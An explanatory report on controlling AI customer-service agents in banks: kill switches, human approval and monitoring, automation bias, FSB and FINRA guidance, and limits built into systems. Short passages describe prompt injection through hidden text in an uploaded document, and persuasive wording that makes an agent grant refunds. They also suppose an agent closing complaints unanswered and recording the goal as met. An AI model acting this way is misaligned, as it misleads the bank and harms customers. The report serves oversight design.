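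The formula counts customers but does not measure how badly each one is affected. A wrong payment date may do one person no harm and make another miss a mortgage payment.

### Why the night matters

A customer who spotted a wrong date at two in the afternoon could ring the bank and reach a person, and whoever loaded the update would be at work. At two in the morning most customers are asleep, and any who notice the error will contact the agent, which follows the same faulty rule and may tell them the date is right.

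Deciding whether to stop an agent also takes longer. It requires someone who knows the product well enough to say that the date is wrong, someone who can turn the agent off, and someone who can accept that customers will lose a service. During the day, these are often three people in different departments. At night, there may be only one reviewer, who can't do any of these things with confidence.

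A bank may run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and a faulty rule reaches all of them together. Different agents can also share a fault, because large firms now build many agents on one platform, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how to document what an agent may do. A corrupted tool or overly broad permissions on that platform can affect every agent built on it. Assessing each agent separately would not reveal the common cause, so a reviewer who finds and stops the fault in one agent may leave it active in others.

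Stopping the agent also does not help customers who have already acted on what it told them. Suppose the agent confirms at 23:00 that a payment will leave on the 25th, but records the 15th. The customer spends the money, the payment goes out ten days early, and the account is overdrawn. The bank can correct the record at midnight, but somebody still has to contact the customer. Wrong answers in the night's other 15,000 conversations, where the agent changed nothing, are even harder to fix because there is no record to correct.

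Human night shifts make mistakes too, and theirs are harder to clear up. If 250 handlers each mistyped one change in a hundred, the bank would have 50 wrong changes every night, each with its own cause, and no search would find them all. To stop a bad practice, 17 team leaders would have to tell every handler, including those in the middle of a call. The bank can stop an agent everywhere within seconds if it has built a switch to do so. Since all 100 of the agent's errors come from one rule, the bank can also find and correct them together. An agent that fails badly on one night a year may still do less harm than the staff it replaced, provided someone can use the switch.

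### How often agents get customer work wrong

The share of wrong actions in the overnight case is invented. The closest real evidence comes from benchmarks, sets of test tasks in which an agent deals with simulated customers and systems.

One of these, τ-Banking, covers customer support at a fictional bank. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks in which the agent has to find the right procedures among 698 documents, talk to the customer and make the correct changes. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policies and the card's recent transactions mean the agent should cancel it instead. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best system completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. Even when the researchers gave agents the relevant documents, the best result was about 40%.

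Results have improved quickly. Sierra, which is behind the benchmark and also sells customer-service agents, reported a score of 37.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its update *τ-knowledge* (2026). ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) dates that result to May. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%.

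Single-attempt scores do not show whether an agent that succeeds today would succeed with the same request tomorrow. Researchers use a stricter measure, pass^k, to estimate how often an agent would succeed on all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent completes a task in six of eight attempts, its single-attempt score is 75%. Only 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain no failure, so its pass^4 is 21%, and its pass^8 is zero. On τ-Banking, Shi and colleagues found that no system's pass^4 exceeded 13.4%, and Sierra reports 20.6% for GPT-5.5.

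*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four more recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. In the 25 tasks that involved a conversation, the models met every requirement in 36.5% to 44% of attempts. Depending on the model, they completed between 0% and 20% of tasks on all eight attempts. The models conversed with a simulated bank employee, and the work was mostly commercial, so an agent serving retail customers could get quite different results.

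Models with similar averages can fail in very different ways. GPT-6.1 Sol completed five of the 25 tasks every time and eleven of them never. Grok 4.7 completed none every time, but only three never. A bank could discover most of Sol's weak spots in testing and keep those tasks away from it. Grok's failures were more scattered, so one successful test run would say little about the next customer. (The expected number of failures in a night still depends on the single-attempt rate, since the agent handles each customer's request only once.)

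An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated service tasks in regulated industries. In banking, 94% of runs ended with the correct result, such as a properly filed dispute, but fewer than 6% also followed the required process. An agent might file the dispute without telling the customer that the bank also needs it in writing, and a check on account changes would not detect the omission. The test did not include the newest leading models, and its automated judge failed a run for any single breach. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of the runs used to tune it.

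None of these percentages should be used directly in the formula, because the tasks are deliberately hard and a failure may only mean unfinished work. Sierra says that leading models routinely pass 80% of tasks in its older airline, retail and telecoms tests, but *J-tau* (2026) reports that those tests still contain invalid tasks and that the way they combine scores overstates some models' performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excludes 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors. On the remaining 26, it reports moderate gains in reliability over two years of model releases, up to mid-2026. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules for every model.

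Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own, because no one catches the other 10%. Moving a payment date is far easier than most of the benchmark tasks, and a bank might reasonably expect an agent to get it right nearly every time. But if the overnight agent also took on 50 requests an hour as hard as those in τ-Banking and got half of them wrong, it would add 25 failures an hour, twice as many as the faulty update causes. An emergency stop is little use against such errors because they do not start at a particular moment, so no sudden change would prompt anyone to use it.

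### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stockbrokers faced the problem of stopping fast software well before banks had AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of the system that sent its orders to the market.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how the failure happened. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers but missed the last one, and no one checked. That server still held an old, unused function, which the new type of order happened to activate. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. As a result, the server responded to 212 small customer orders by sending new orders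 to the market without limit. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million.

From about 08:01, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 09:30, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit and could not stop any orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, so it kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. Most of the damage therefore came after people could see that something was wrong, in the time it took them to decide what to do and to stop the router.

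The US market access rule already covered all this. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders before they reach the market, and to keep those controls under their direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. It also requires automatic checks against credit and capital limits, and immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff. In effect, regulators had accepted that people could not watch each order, and required firms to build the limits into the software. Knight had not done so adequately, and paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticised the firm for checking that its existing controls worked without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

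Knight's case resembles that of a bank's agent in the missed warnings and the lack of a procedure, but harm builds up much more slowly at the bank. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while the overnight agent changes about ten accounts a minute. Nobody could have decided quickly enough to save Knight from a serious loss. If a bank took an hour to respond to the rare fault, it would have to put things right for about 12 customers.

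But Knight's error was much easier to define. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the problem. The overnight agent receives 5,000 requests and makes 5,000 changes, so the totals match even when the dates are wrong. Knight also bore most of its losses, which gave it a strong reason to stop, whereas a bank's customers may be the first to lose money from its agent's mistakes. And an investor whose broker stops trading can often use another, but a customer with a stolen card at 02:00 can rely only on their own bank to block it.

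### Ways to stop an agent, and what they cost customers

A kill switch halts an agent or reduces what it may do. Brokers now treat it as an ordinary precaution. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, asks highly automated firms what controls, such as kill switches, they use against misbehaving algorithms. For a bank, the technical part is fairly simple, as long as the switch also cancels queued actions and works even if the agent does not respond. Deciding how much to turn off is harder.

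If the bank shuts down the whole overnight agent at midnight, it prevents the 75 wrong changes still to come, but it also turns away 15,000 conversations, or 200 for each customer it protects. Some of those conversations are with customers who have lost a card or are watching a fraud happen. If the bank turns off only payment-date changes, 750 customers have to wait until morning, ten for each one it protects. Most of them lose very little by waiting, though someone whose payment is due at dawn might lose a lot.

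The second option is graded fallback, in which the bank reduces the agent's powers in steps. It might first disable one type of action, then restrict the agent to answering questions, and finally replace it with a recorded message and a way to freeze cards that works without the agent. The bank needs that last step anyway, because an outage at its AI supplier could turn the agent off without warning. The FSB includes business continuity among the risks it wants firms to manage when they rely on outside AI companies.

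Falling back to people carries risk because they can take over only a small fraction of the agent's conversations. At six minutes per conversation, five on-call employees can handle 50 an hour, and the agent was handling 2,500. The employees would have to deal with lost cards, fraud and customers in distress, and leave everything else until morning. A backup model may not help either. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, which had no conversation, all four models deducted processing fees from a refund and then charged the same fees again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts, although the models came from four different companies. A bank that had switched from one to another would probably have repeated the mistake.

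Hsu and colleagues distinguish agents that ask a person for help when they get stuck from those that must stop safely on their own. They suggest, without having measured it, that an agent of the second kind with a well-tested safe state may be less risky than one that relies on people who respond slowly. The argument fits the overnight case, where help may be an hour away. They propose testing a handoff by measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge the request, how long it takes before that person is competently in control, and what the agent does in the meantime. The agent also has to know when to ask. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have generally improved at this on customer-service tasks, in that their stated confidence separates successes from failures more accurately.

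An automatic pause stops the agent without waiting for a person to decide. The bank sets a limit, such as 1,000 account changes in an hour, and the software stops the agent when it exceeds that limit. FINRA describes a gentler version for brokers, the soft block, which holds an unusual order until a trader releases it. An automatic pause would have stopped Knight's router within moments, but it would miss the overnight fault because 625 changes an hour is normal for this agent. A pause linked to the number of alerts from the AI monitor would do little better, since most alerts are false alarms even on a bad night.

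Automatic pauses work better when they are triggered by a mismatch between quantities that ought to match. If an agent charges more returned-payment fees than there are returned payments, the software can stop it before anyone has identified the cause. The main drawback of simple volume limits is false alarms, which tend to occur when customers most need the service. After a storm, an insurer's agent might receive ten times its usual number of claims in a night, all of them genuine.

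How much stopping an agent achieves depends on which of its actions the bank can undo. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by reversibility. Drafts and internal notes are easy to take back, messages to customers are hard to take back, card blocks are partly reversible, and money transfers are irreversible. This is a sensible starting point, but an action's class does not determine how much harm it does. For example, a bank can unfreeze a card in seconds, but that does not help a customer who could not pay for a taxi home the night before.

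Correcting many accounts at once is also risky. Some of the 100 customers may have noticed the error and changed the date back themselves. If the bank restores every account to its earlier state without checking, it will undo their corrections or other changes they made later that night.

If the bank cannot reverse an action, it can have the agent place the change or payment in a queue, so that staff have time to cancel it before it takes effect. The length of the delay is subtracted from the total time in the formula. With a two-hour delay, a fault that the bank finds and stops after 90 minutes affects nobody, as long as staff also clear the queue. If the bank finds it after eight hours, it affects 75 customers instead of 100. A delay until 09:00 would give the day staff a chance to catch all 100, but only if somebody checks the queue. Otherwise the same errors take effect three hours after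 they arrive.

Customers have to wait during that time. A few hours might be tolerable for a payment to a new recipient, but for someone trying to pay a hotel at midnight, the wait would defeat the purpose of a round-the-clock service. The agent also has to say clearly that the payment has not been sent yet, because a customer who believes it has may not arrange another one.

All these measures except the automatic pause need someone with the authority to use them. The easiest improvement to the overnight case is probably to let the reviewer disable one type of action until morning after seeing two matching errors, without asking anyone. A duty manager who has agreed to answer the phone within ten minutes would decide on a full shutdown. At 23:05, with 13 customers affected, the reviewer would turn off payment-date changes and ring the manager about shutting down the whole agent. The bank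 has to accept in advance that a false alarm will make several hundred people wait overnight for nothing, because a reviewer who expects to be blamed for one will want a third or perhaps a fourth example before acting.

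## Control: human approval, human monitoring and limits set in advance

Turning off payment-date changes at 23:05 spares most of the night's customers, but 13 already have the wrong date. To protect those 13, the bank would have had to control the agent before it acted. A person could approve each change, or the bank could set limits in advance on what the agent may do and build them into its systems. Someone could also watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, though this often comes too late for the first few customers.

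### Meaningful and nominal control

An agent can in practice decide every change even when a person has to approve each one. Suppose the bank gives an employee a queue of the agent's proposed changes, with an "approve" button beside each. The screen shows the agent's one-line summary but not the conversation. The employee has a target of 200 approvals an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and needs a team leader's permission to reject anything.

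Control is meaningful when the people who exercise it have the ability, information, authority and time to change what the system does. The employee in this example may have the ability but lacks the other three. In its June draft, the FSB also mentions incentive. A reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason not to look closely, so the FSB suggests performance measures that reward good decisions. It also suggests that the staff who monitor an agent after launch should not be the ones who designed it.

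The Global Financial Markets Association, an umbrella group for three trade associations of banks and securities firms, broadly agreed in its reply to the draft. GFMA (2026) wants regulators to judge oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step exists. Under that standard, a bank could justify dropping a useless review, but it could not defend itself just by showing that someone had pressed "approve".

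### Three forms of human oversight

With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The FSB suggests this for cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. In a contact centre, the AI agent might prepare a £150 refund, and an employee would read the conversation before releasing the money. Approval stops working when there are more cases than the employee can properly read. It also fails, less visibly, when the employee sees only the agent's account of the case, because the employee can't consider facts the agent left out.

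With a human on the loop, the agent acts alone and a person steps in periodically or when alerted. The FSB's example is a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts staff when software detects frustration in the customer's wording, or when there are more requests than the AI can handle. The alert is the weak point, since a customer who calmly writes that they have been in hospital and will miss this month's payment doesn't sound frustrated, and staff may not be alerted. The second trigger gives staff extra work when demand is highest.

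With a human in command, people decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its limits, but they don't follow individual actions. The FSB considers this form suitable for highly autonomous systems such as agents. For example, the head of customer service might decide that the agent can move a payment by up to 14 days unless the account is in arrears. The arrangement fails in situations that nobody foresaw, and when the people in command make a mistake, the agent repeats it for every affected customer. The overnight bank already has people in command, who set the agent's permissions and loaded the faulty update.

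A bank can use all three forms of control for the same agent. It might have a person approve large refunds, rely on alerts for conversations about debt, and set fixed limits for everything else. The FSB suggests defining when to switch from one form to another, for example if the agent's performance drops or a customer asks to speak to a person.

### Approving 5,000 changes a night

Checking a proposed account change against the customer's request might take two minutes. For the overnight agent's 5,000 changes, that comes to about 167 hours, or 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. The bank would need 250 human handlers to hold the same night's conversations, so it could probably afford to have people approve every change. But the 21 reviewers would be busy 99% of the time and would struggle to clear the backlog after any burst of requests, so customers would wait. The bank would also need more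 reviewers to cover breaks.

Having people approve every change would help with the faulty update, though less than one might expect. Each reviewer would see about 238 changes in the night, of which roughly five would be wrong. At one every hour and 40 minutes, each error would look like a one-off. If the reviewers caught 70% of the errors and recorded them in a shared list, the second error would appear there after about 14 minutes, but somebody would have to be reading the list. In the old contact centre, the team leader noticed repeated problems by hearing the same question twice.

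If the bank requires human approval for only the riskiest 4% of changes, the reviewer has 200 to check. Checking them takes 400 minutes, or just under seven hours, so one person can do it in a shift. If the requests arrive at random through the night, a customer waits about five minutes on average before the reviewer starts on their case. The reviewer has little time left for the AI monitor's alerts, so the bank needs a second person to read those.

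This is much cheaper, but the bank has to choose which 4% to review. It would probably choose changes that can cost a customer thousands of pounds, such as a higher card limit or a new standing order to an unfamiliar account. A changed payment date would rank near the bottom. The reviewer could check every one of the chosen changes correctly and never see any of the 100 errors. If the bank chose the 200 at random instead, the reviewer would see a few of the errors, but most of the dangerous changes would go through without approval.

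It would have been better for a person to approve the rule. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large bank uses an agent to propose new fraud detection rules, and its analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The underlying system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. The Asian Banker treats this kind of approval as the most hands-on form of oversight and warns of its limits, but it can work at that scale because the analysts approve rules rather than transactions.

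The overnight bank could do the same with updates to its agent's instructions. If a second employee had run the evening's update on 100 past requests and checked the results, there would have been an 87% chance that at least one result was wrong, since the fault affects 2% of changes. At two minutes per request, the check would take about three hours and 20 minutes. No other use of staff time in this case prevents as much harm, but the check catches only faults introduced by an update.

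### Automation bias

These figures assume that reviewers properly check what they approve. But experiments have found that even experts show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 images. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The images contained the same kind of evidence in both cases, and the radiologists had a professional duty to examine it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. A bank's agent that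 gets 98% of its changes right would have a similar effect on the people checking them.

Rare errors are also hard to spot even when no machine makes a suggestion. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a payment date is a different task, so the 30% doesn't carry over directly. If it did, reviewers checking every change through the night would still approve 30 of the 100 wrong changes, assuming nobody noticed the pattern and stopped the agent.

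Some evidence on agents in everyday use comes from software development. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users of its coding agent let it act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Rather than becoming complacent, they seem to have moved from approving actions in advance (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). That may be sensible for a programmer who can see the code and undo a change, but a bank reviewer can't undo a payment so easily, and a customer bears the cost of a missed mistake.

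The FSB recommends looking for rubber-stamping, where people consistently approve what an agent recommends without changing it. This is worth doing, but approval rates are limited evidence of whether a reviewer is checking the changes. On the night of the faulty update, a perfect reviewer who saw a random 200 changes would approve 196 of them, and one who never looked would approve all 200. On a normal night, when nearly every change is right, their approval rates would be almost identical. The bank would learn more by planting a few wrong changes in the queue, which is also a way to test an AI monitor.

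For the riskiest cases, the bank could also have the reviewer read the customer's request and decide what should happen before seeing the agent's proposal. That takes longer than two minutes, but it gives the bank an independent decision to compare with the agent's. It may be feasible with 200 approvals a night, but not with 5,000.

### Whether approval defeats the purpose of an agent

UK Finance, which represents 300 British financial firms, argued to a forum of UK regulators in November 2025 that rules requiring a human in the loop don't suit agents. Its *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) warns that provisions on human involvement in laws such as the EU's AI Act and data protection rules can seem "fundamentally at odds with agentic AI", since the point of an agent is that it decides without human input. It adds that monitoring every step of an agent's decisions may be extremely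 difficult, and asks regulators to consider risk-based supervision, with attention to outputs and outcomes.

Participants in the Bank of England's discussions with firms early in 2026 also thought that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several doubted that firms could keep validating AI by working out how a model turns inputs into outputs, because the newer models are too complex. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a milder concern, that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents.

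Most of an agent's hundreds of steps are searches, comparisons and drafts that change nothing outside the agent. When a customer asks to move a payment, perhaps only the last step alters the account. UK Finance would clearly be right if a person had to approve every step, but the bank can require approval for only the last one.

The agent also keeps most of its value if it sometimes has to ask for approval. In the overnight case, one reviewer approves 200 changes while the agent handles the other 4,800, along with 15,000 conversations that change nothing. That still takes far fewer people than 250 handlers. Asking for approval once in every 25 changes makes the agent less autonomous, but it seems unlikely to defeat the agent's purpose.

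An approval trigger is a preset condition under which the agent must stop and get a person's consent. The harder objection to these triggers is that the bank has to know in advance which actions are risky. An employee can notice halfway through a routine call that it has stopped being routine, but a trigger only covers situations its designers thought of. UK Finance prefers checking outcomes, which makes sense as a way to catch what the triggers miss. But checking outcomes is a poor replacement for triggers when an action is irreversible, because the check comes too late to prevent it.

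UK Finance also asks regulators to clarify how much human oversight they expect, but warns them not to issue guidance on agents too early. It would rather settle the matter through discussion. Its members may prefer that, though a bank that has to choose a threshold this year would still have nothing definite to follow.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

On 10 June 2026, the FSB published a draft of twelve practices for firms that use AI, the tenth of which covers human oversight. The draft lists "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions as their use scales" among the risks of agents. The FSB also warns that an agent could depart from the firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene in time.

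The FSB's draft suggested that firms define which actions an agent must never take and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions and anything outside the task people originally set. It was stricter about agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. Its suggestions included requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a value the firm chooses, and keeping agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to execute the payment. If a bank adopted that last practice in full, its agent could prepare a transfer at 02:00 but not send it.

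It also proposed that boards consider banning some uses outright, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. A board that did so would be exercising command in the broadest sense, before anyone designed an approval screen.

Firms and campaigners had until 22 July to reply. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* supports the general approach and sets out what the bank calls escalation boundaries. These determine when an agent should stop, ask for confirmation or defer to a person, based on an action's consequences, reversibility and sensitivity, and whether it affects people outside the firm. The bank calls human approval an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. It also warns that human review has practical limits, particularly where several agents work together, and wants firms to add automatic controls that block an action before it takes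 effect.

GFMA asked the FSB to avoid any wording that might require human oversight in every case, arguing that automated controls, alerts and independent testing may work better than manual reviews that add nothing. This is reasonable, but GFMA applied the argument to lower-risk uses and internal staff tools, and it accepted that uses affecting customers may need heavier governance. The argument therefore gives little reason to exempt an agent that changes customers' accounts from human oversight.

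Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, wanted the FSB to go further. Its *Response to Consultation* calls for a strong presumption against full autonomy when an agent acts on customers' money or makes decisions with legal consequences for them. A firm could overcome the presumption with a compelling, documented justification and suitable controls. Better Markets also wants a named senior person to own each high-risk use. It objects to the FSB describing its practices as a menu, because firms with a commercial reason to move fast could choose the practices that validate what they already do. Finally, it wants the risk of the use to determine the minimum level of oversight, so that a small firm can't use its size to justify weak controls on a dangerous agent.

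The final guidance came out on 15 October. CNA reported that the FSB had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they bring. The FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on the importance and risk of the use and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft had already listed those factors. The firmer advice on triggers is the more important change because a firm that follows it has to write down in advance when its agent will stop for approval.

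A trigger is still weaker than the presumption against autonomy that Better Markets asked for, under which an agent needs a person's approval for any action the firm has not justified leaving to it. With triggers alone, the agent acts unless a condition stops it, so it goes ahead in any situation that nobody anticipated. A firm can voluntarily get much of the same protection as the presumption by giving its agent a short list of permitted actions and blocking everything else.

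The guidance is not binding unless a firm's national regulator makes it a requirement. But regulators from the major economies helped write it, so a bank that sets no triggers may have difficulty explaining why.

### Treating agents like staff

The final guidance also dropped the draft's description of agents as "synthetic employees", which JPMorgan Chase and GFMA had both objected to. They accepted that some controls on agents resemble controls on employees, but wanted firms to focus on being able to trace an agent's actions and hold people accountable for them.

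There is a decent case for treating an agent like a new member of staff. A bank already knows how to give a new handler a login, a spending limit, a trial period and a manager. It also reviews what its staff can access and removes access they no longer need. If the bank applies the same routine to an agent, someone has to be responsible for the agent, and nobody gives it wide powers on its first day. Every manager also understands the comparison with staff. Without it, a manager who would never let a trainee refund £5,000 on their own may not think to ask whether a piece of software can.

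The comparison with human staff fails for controls that rely on human psychology, such as training and the threat of dismissal. A complaints handler told to reduce the number of open complaints knows that closing them unanswered is cheating, but an agent given the same instruction might do so and record the goal as met.

Personnel controls also assume that employees are separate people. A manager can take a handler who misunderstands a rule off the phones, but if an agent misunderstands it, every copy of that agent does too. A trial period is also less informative for an agent, because a new model or tool can change how it behaves.

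Firms may also come to blame the agent, even though managers can't meaningfully discipline software as they would an employee who breaks a rule. To address this, JPMorgan Chase says every agent should have an identifiable human owner who is responsible for its approved use and its controls.

Controls on staff can also work on AI agents if they don't depend on the worker being human. Separate identities, spending limits, restricted access and a second person's approval often work better on software than on people, because the bank can enforce them automatically. A trial period works if the bank repeats it after every significant change. Appraisals and appeals to good judgement don't work on software.

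### Building limits into the system

A bank can put a limit in the agent's instructions or in the systems the agent uses. If the instructions prohibit refunds above £25, the limit holds only as long as the model follows them. A customer might claim that a manager has already agreed to £200, or upload a document with hidden text that the model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. A refund system that rejects anything above £25 from this agent enforces the limit even if the model is misled.

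JPMorgan Chase therefore recommends checking each action when the agent attempts it. The check should not rely on unverified information from the agent, the customer, other agents or documents the agent has found. It covers what action the agent is attempting, under what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence.

The first limit is a list of permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions is easier to write but riskier, because the agent can then do anything its designers forgot to forbid. The second limit is a value threshold, which can apply to a single action, to one customer over a month or to everything the agent does in a night. Most problems with thresholds come from applying them only to single actions.

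The bank should also give the agent the least access it needs for the task. The FSB extends this principle to any other agents that the agent calls on. An agent helping one customer doesn't need access to anyone else's records. The bank can grant access to that customer's account once they pass the identity check and withdraw it when the conversation ends. If someone then tricks the agent into looking for other customers' details, it cannot retrieve them.

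Each agent needs its own identity for these limits to work. Suppose a card agent can't make transfers but can ask a payments agent for help. If the payments system registers only a valid request from the payments agent, the card agent has obtained a transfer it wasn't allowed to make. The system has to identify who started the request and apply the stricter set of permissions. JPMorgan Chase suggests keeping records of how authority passed from one agent to the next, so staff can later work out who authorised an important action.

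Finally, the agent must hand some cases to a person whatever the amount involved, just as human handlers pass on suspected fraud, bereavements and complaints. If nobody is available to take a case at 03:00, the agent can freeze a card or hold a payment, tell the customer clearly that the matter is unresolved and book a call for the morning.

The table gives example limits for four common tasks. The amounts are invented, and a real bank would set them based on its own losses and complaints. A payment arrangement here means an agreement to pay a debt later or in smaller amounts.

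| Task | Agent may do alone | An employee must approve | Agent must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card replacement | Freeze the card and send a new one to an address the bank has held for at least 30 days | Sending a card to a newer address | The customer doesn't recognise a payment |
| Fee refund | Up to £25 at a time | More than £25, up to £200 | More than £200, or any complaint |
| Payment arrangement | Move one payment by up to 14 days, once in six months | A longer or repeated delay | Reduced payments, or any mention of illness, job loss or bereavement |
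| Transfer | Up to £1,000 a day between the customer's own accounts | A payment of up to £1,000 to someone the customer has paid before | A larger payment to someone else, a new recipient, or signs that someone is coaching the customer |

The second column is narrow for transfers to other people because the bank may never get that money back. The 30-day rule for cards addresses a common fraud that combines two requests, each of which looks harmless on its own. Someone who has got into an account changes the address and then orders a card to it.

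This table would not have prevented the overnight fault. An agent that moves a payment to the 25th when the customer asked for the 15th is still within its 14-day limit, so the system accepts the change. The limit keeps the date from being wrong by more than two weeks, but it has no effect on how often the agent gets it wrong. To catch the error, the bank needs to compare the new date with the customer's request.

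### When small permitted actions add up

Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up over many actions. If somebody found wording that reliably persuaded the agent to refund a fee, and posted it online, all 20,000 of the night's conversations could end in a £25 refund. The bank would lose £500,000 without the agent once exceeding its £25 refund limit. Human handlers with the same limit could in theory lose just as much, but only if the same wording persuaded all 250 of them.

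The bank can deal with this by also limiting the total refunded. If it allows each customer £50 in refunds a year, no one can claim £25 every night. If it also lets the agent refund up to £5,000 a night across all customers, the agent can make 200 refunds of £25 before an employee has to approve any more. Honest customers then have to wait too. That delay is reasonable for a refund, but the bank would not want customers reporting stolen cards to wait.

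Limits are harder to write for harm to a single customer. Suppose that in one week a customer postpones a loan payment by ten days, asks for a refund of a £25 late fee and transfers £300 out of savings. The agent is allowed to handle each request without human approval. Together, the requests suggest that the customer is running out of money, and an employee who handled all three might have asked about it. The table treats them as separate tasks, and the customer never mentions illness or losing a job, so nothing triggers a hand-over.

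A bank could count such signs across tasks and have an employee contact anyone who shows several of them in a month. Some of those customers will have a harmless explanation, such as a holiday or a new sofa. The bank should use this kind of trigger to involve an employee, not to refuse the request, because a phone call is a minor inconvenience, whereas an automatic block on an account could do the customer real harm.

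The daily transfer limit has a similar gap. A customer with a gambling problem could move £1,000 from savings to a current account at two o'clock every morning and spend it before dawn, losing £14,000 in 14 nights. The agent would be doing what the customer asked each time, and a monitor that checks one conversation at a time would not flag any of them. A limit of £5,000 over 30 days would require an employee's approval on the sixth night. The employee would also need to see the amounts and times of the five earlier transfers, because the sixth request on its own would look like an ordinary transfer between the customer's accounts.

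## The duty to supervise: what the rules ask when the worker is software

The bank chose all of these limits itself. No regulator told it to cap refunds at £25 or to bring in an employee on the sixth night. Regulators in most financial centres require a firm to supervise those who act for it, but they wrote much of that law for human staff. Some of it applies to software unchanged, while other parts depend on exams, meetings and managers, which have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

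### Supervision is separate from results

The duty to supervise requires a firm to run a reasonable system for preventing and detecting breaches. It is separate from liability for harm to customers. If a broker's AI agent tells 300 customers to buy a fund and the broker has no means of noticing that the agent is giving advice, the broker has failed to supervise, even if the fund rises and nobody complains.

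Suppose another broker tested its agent thoroughly, blocked it from discussing customers' personal finances and had staff read a sensible sample of conversations, but the agent still gave a customer one bad recommendation. The broker may owe the customer compensation and may have broken the rules on advice, but its supervision could well have been adequate.

Under US securities law, the SEC can penalise a firm or manager for failing to supervise "another person" who breaks the law. Software is not a person, so when an AI agent breaks a rule the breach is the firm's own, and the provision may not apply unless an employee also did something wrong. FINRA's supervision rule avoids this gap because FINRA can charge a broker with having a deficient supervisory system even if nobody broke any other rule.

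### What US brokers must do

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each broker to supervise its "associated persons" (essentially its human staff) through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The broker has to assign every registered employee to a qualified supervisor and hold a compliance meeting with each of them at least once a year. A registered principal, a manager who has passed a supervisory exam, reviews transactions and customer correspondence. The reviewer must record what they reviewed, when, and what they did about it, and merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it.

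An agent can't take an exam or learn from an annual meeting, but the duties to write procedures and to review transactions and messages cover the broker's business whether a person or software carries it out. The same is true of Rule 3120, which requires the broker to test its supervisory procedures every year and report the results to senior management.

FINRA discussed the risks of agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter *GenAI* confirms that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply. The risks it lists include agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval", agents exceeding their authority, and chains of steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the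 loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

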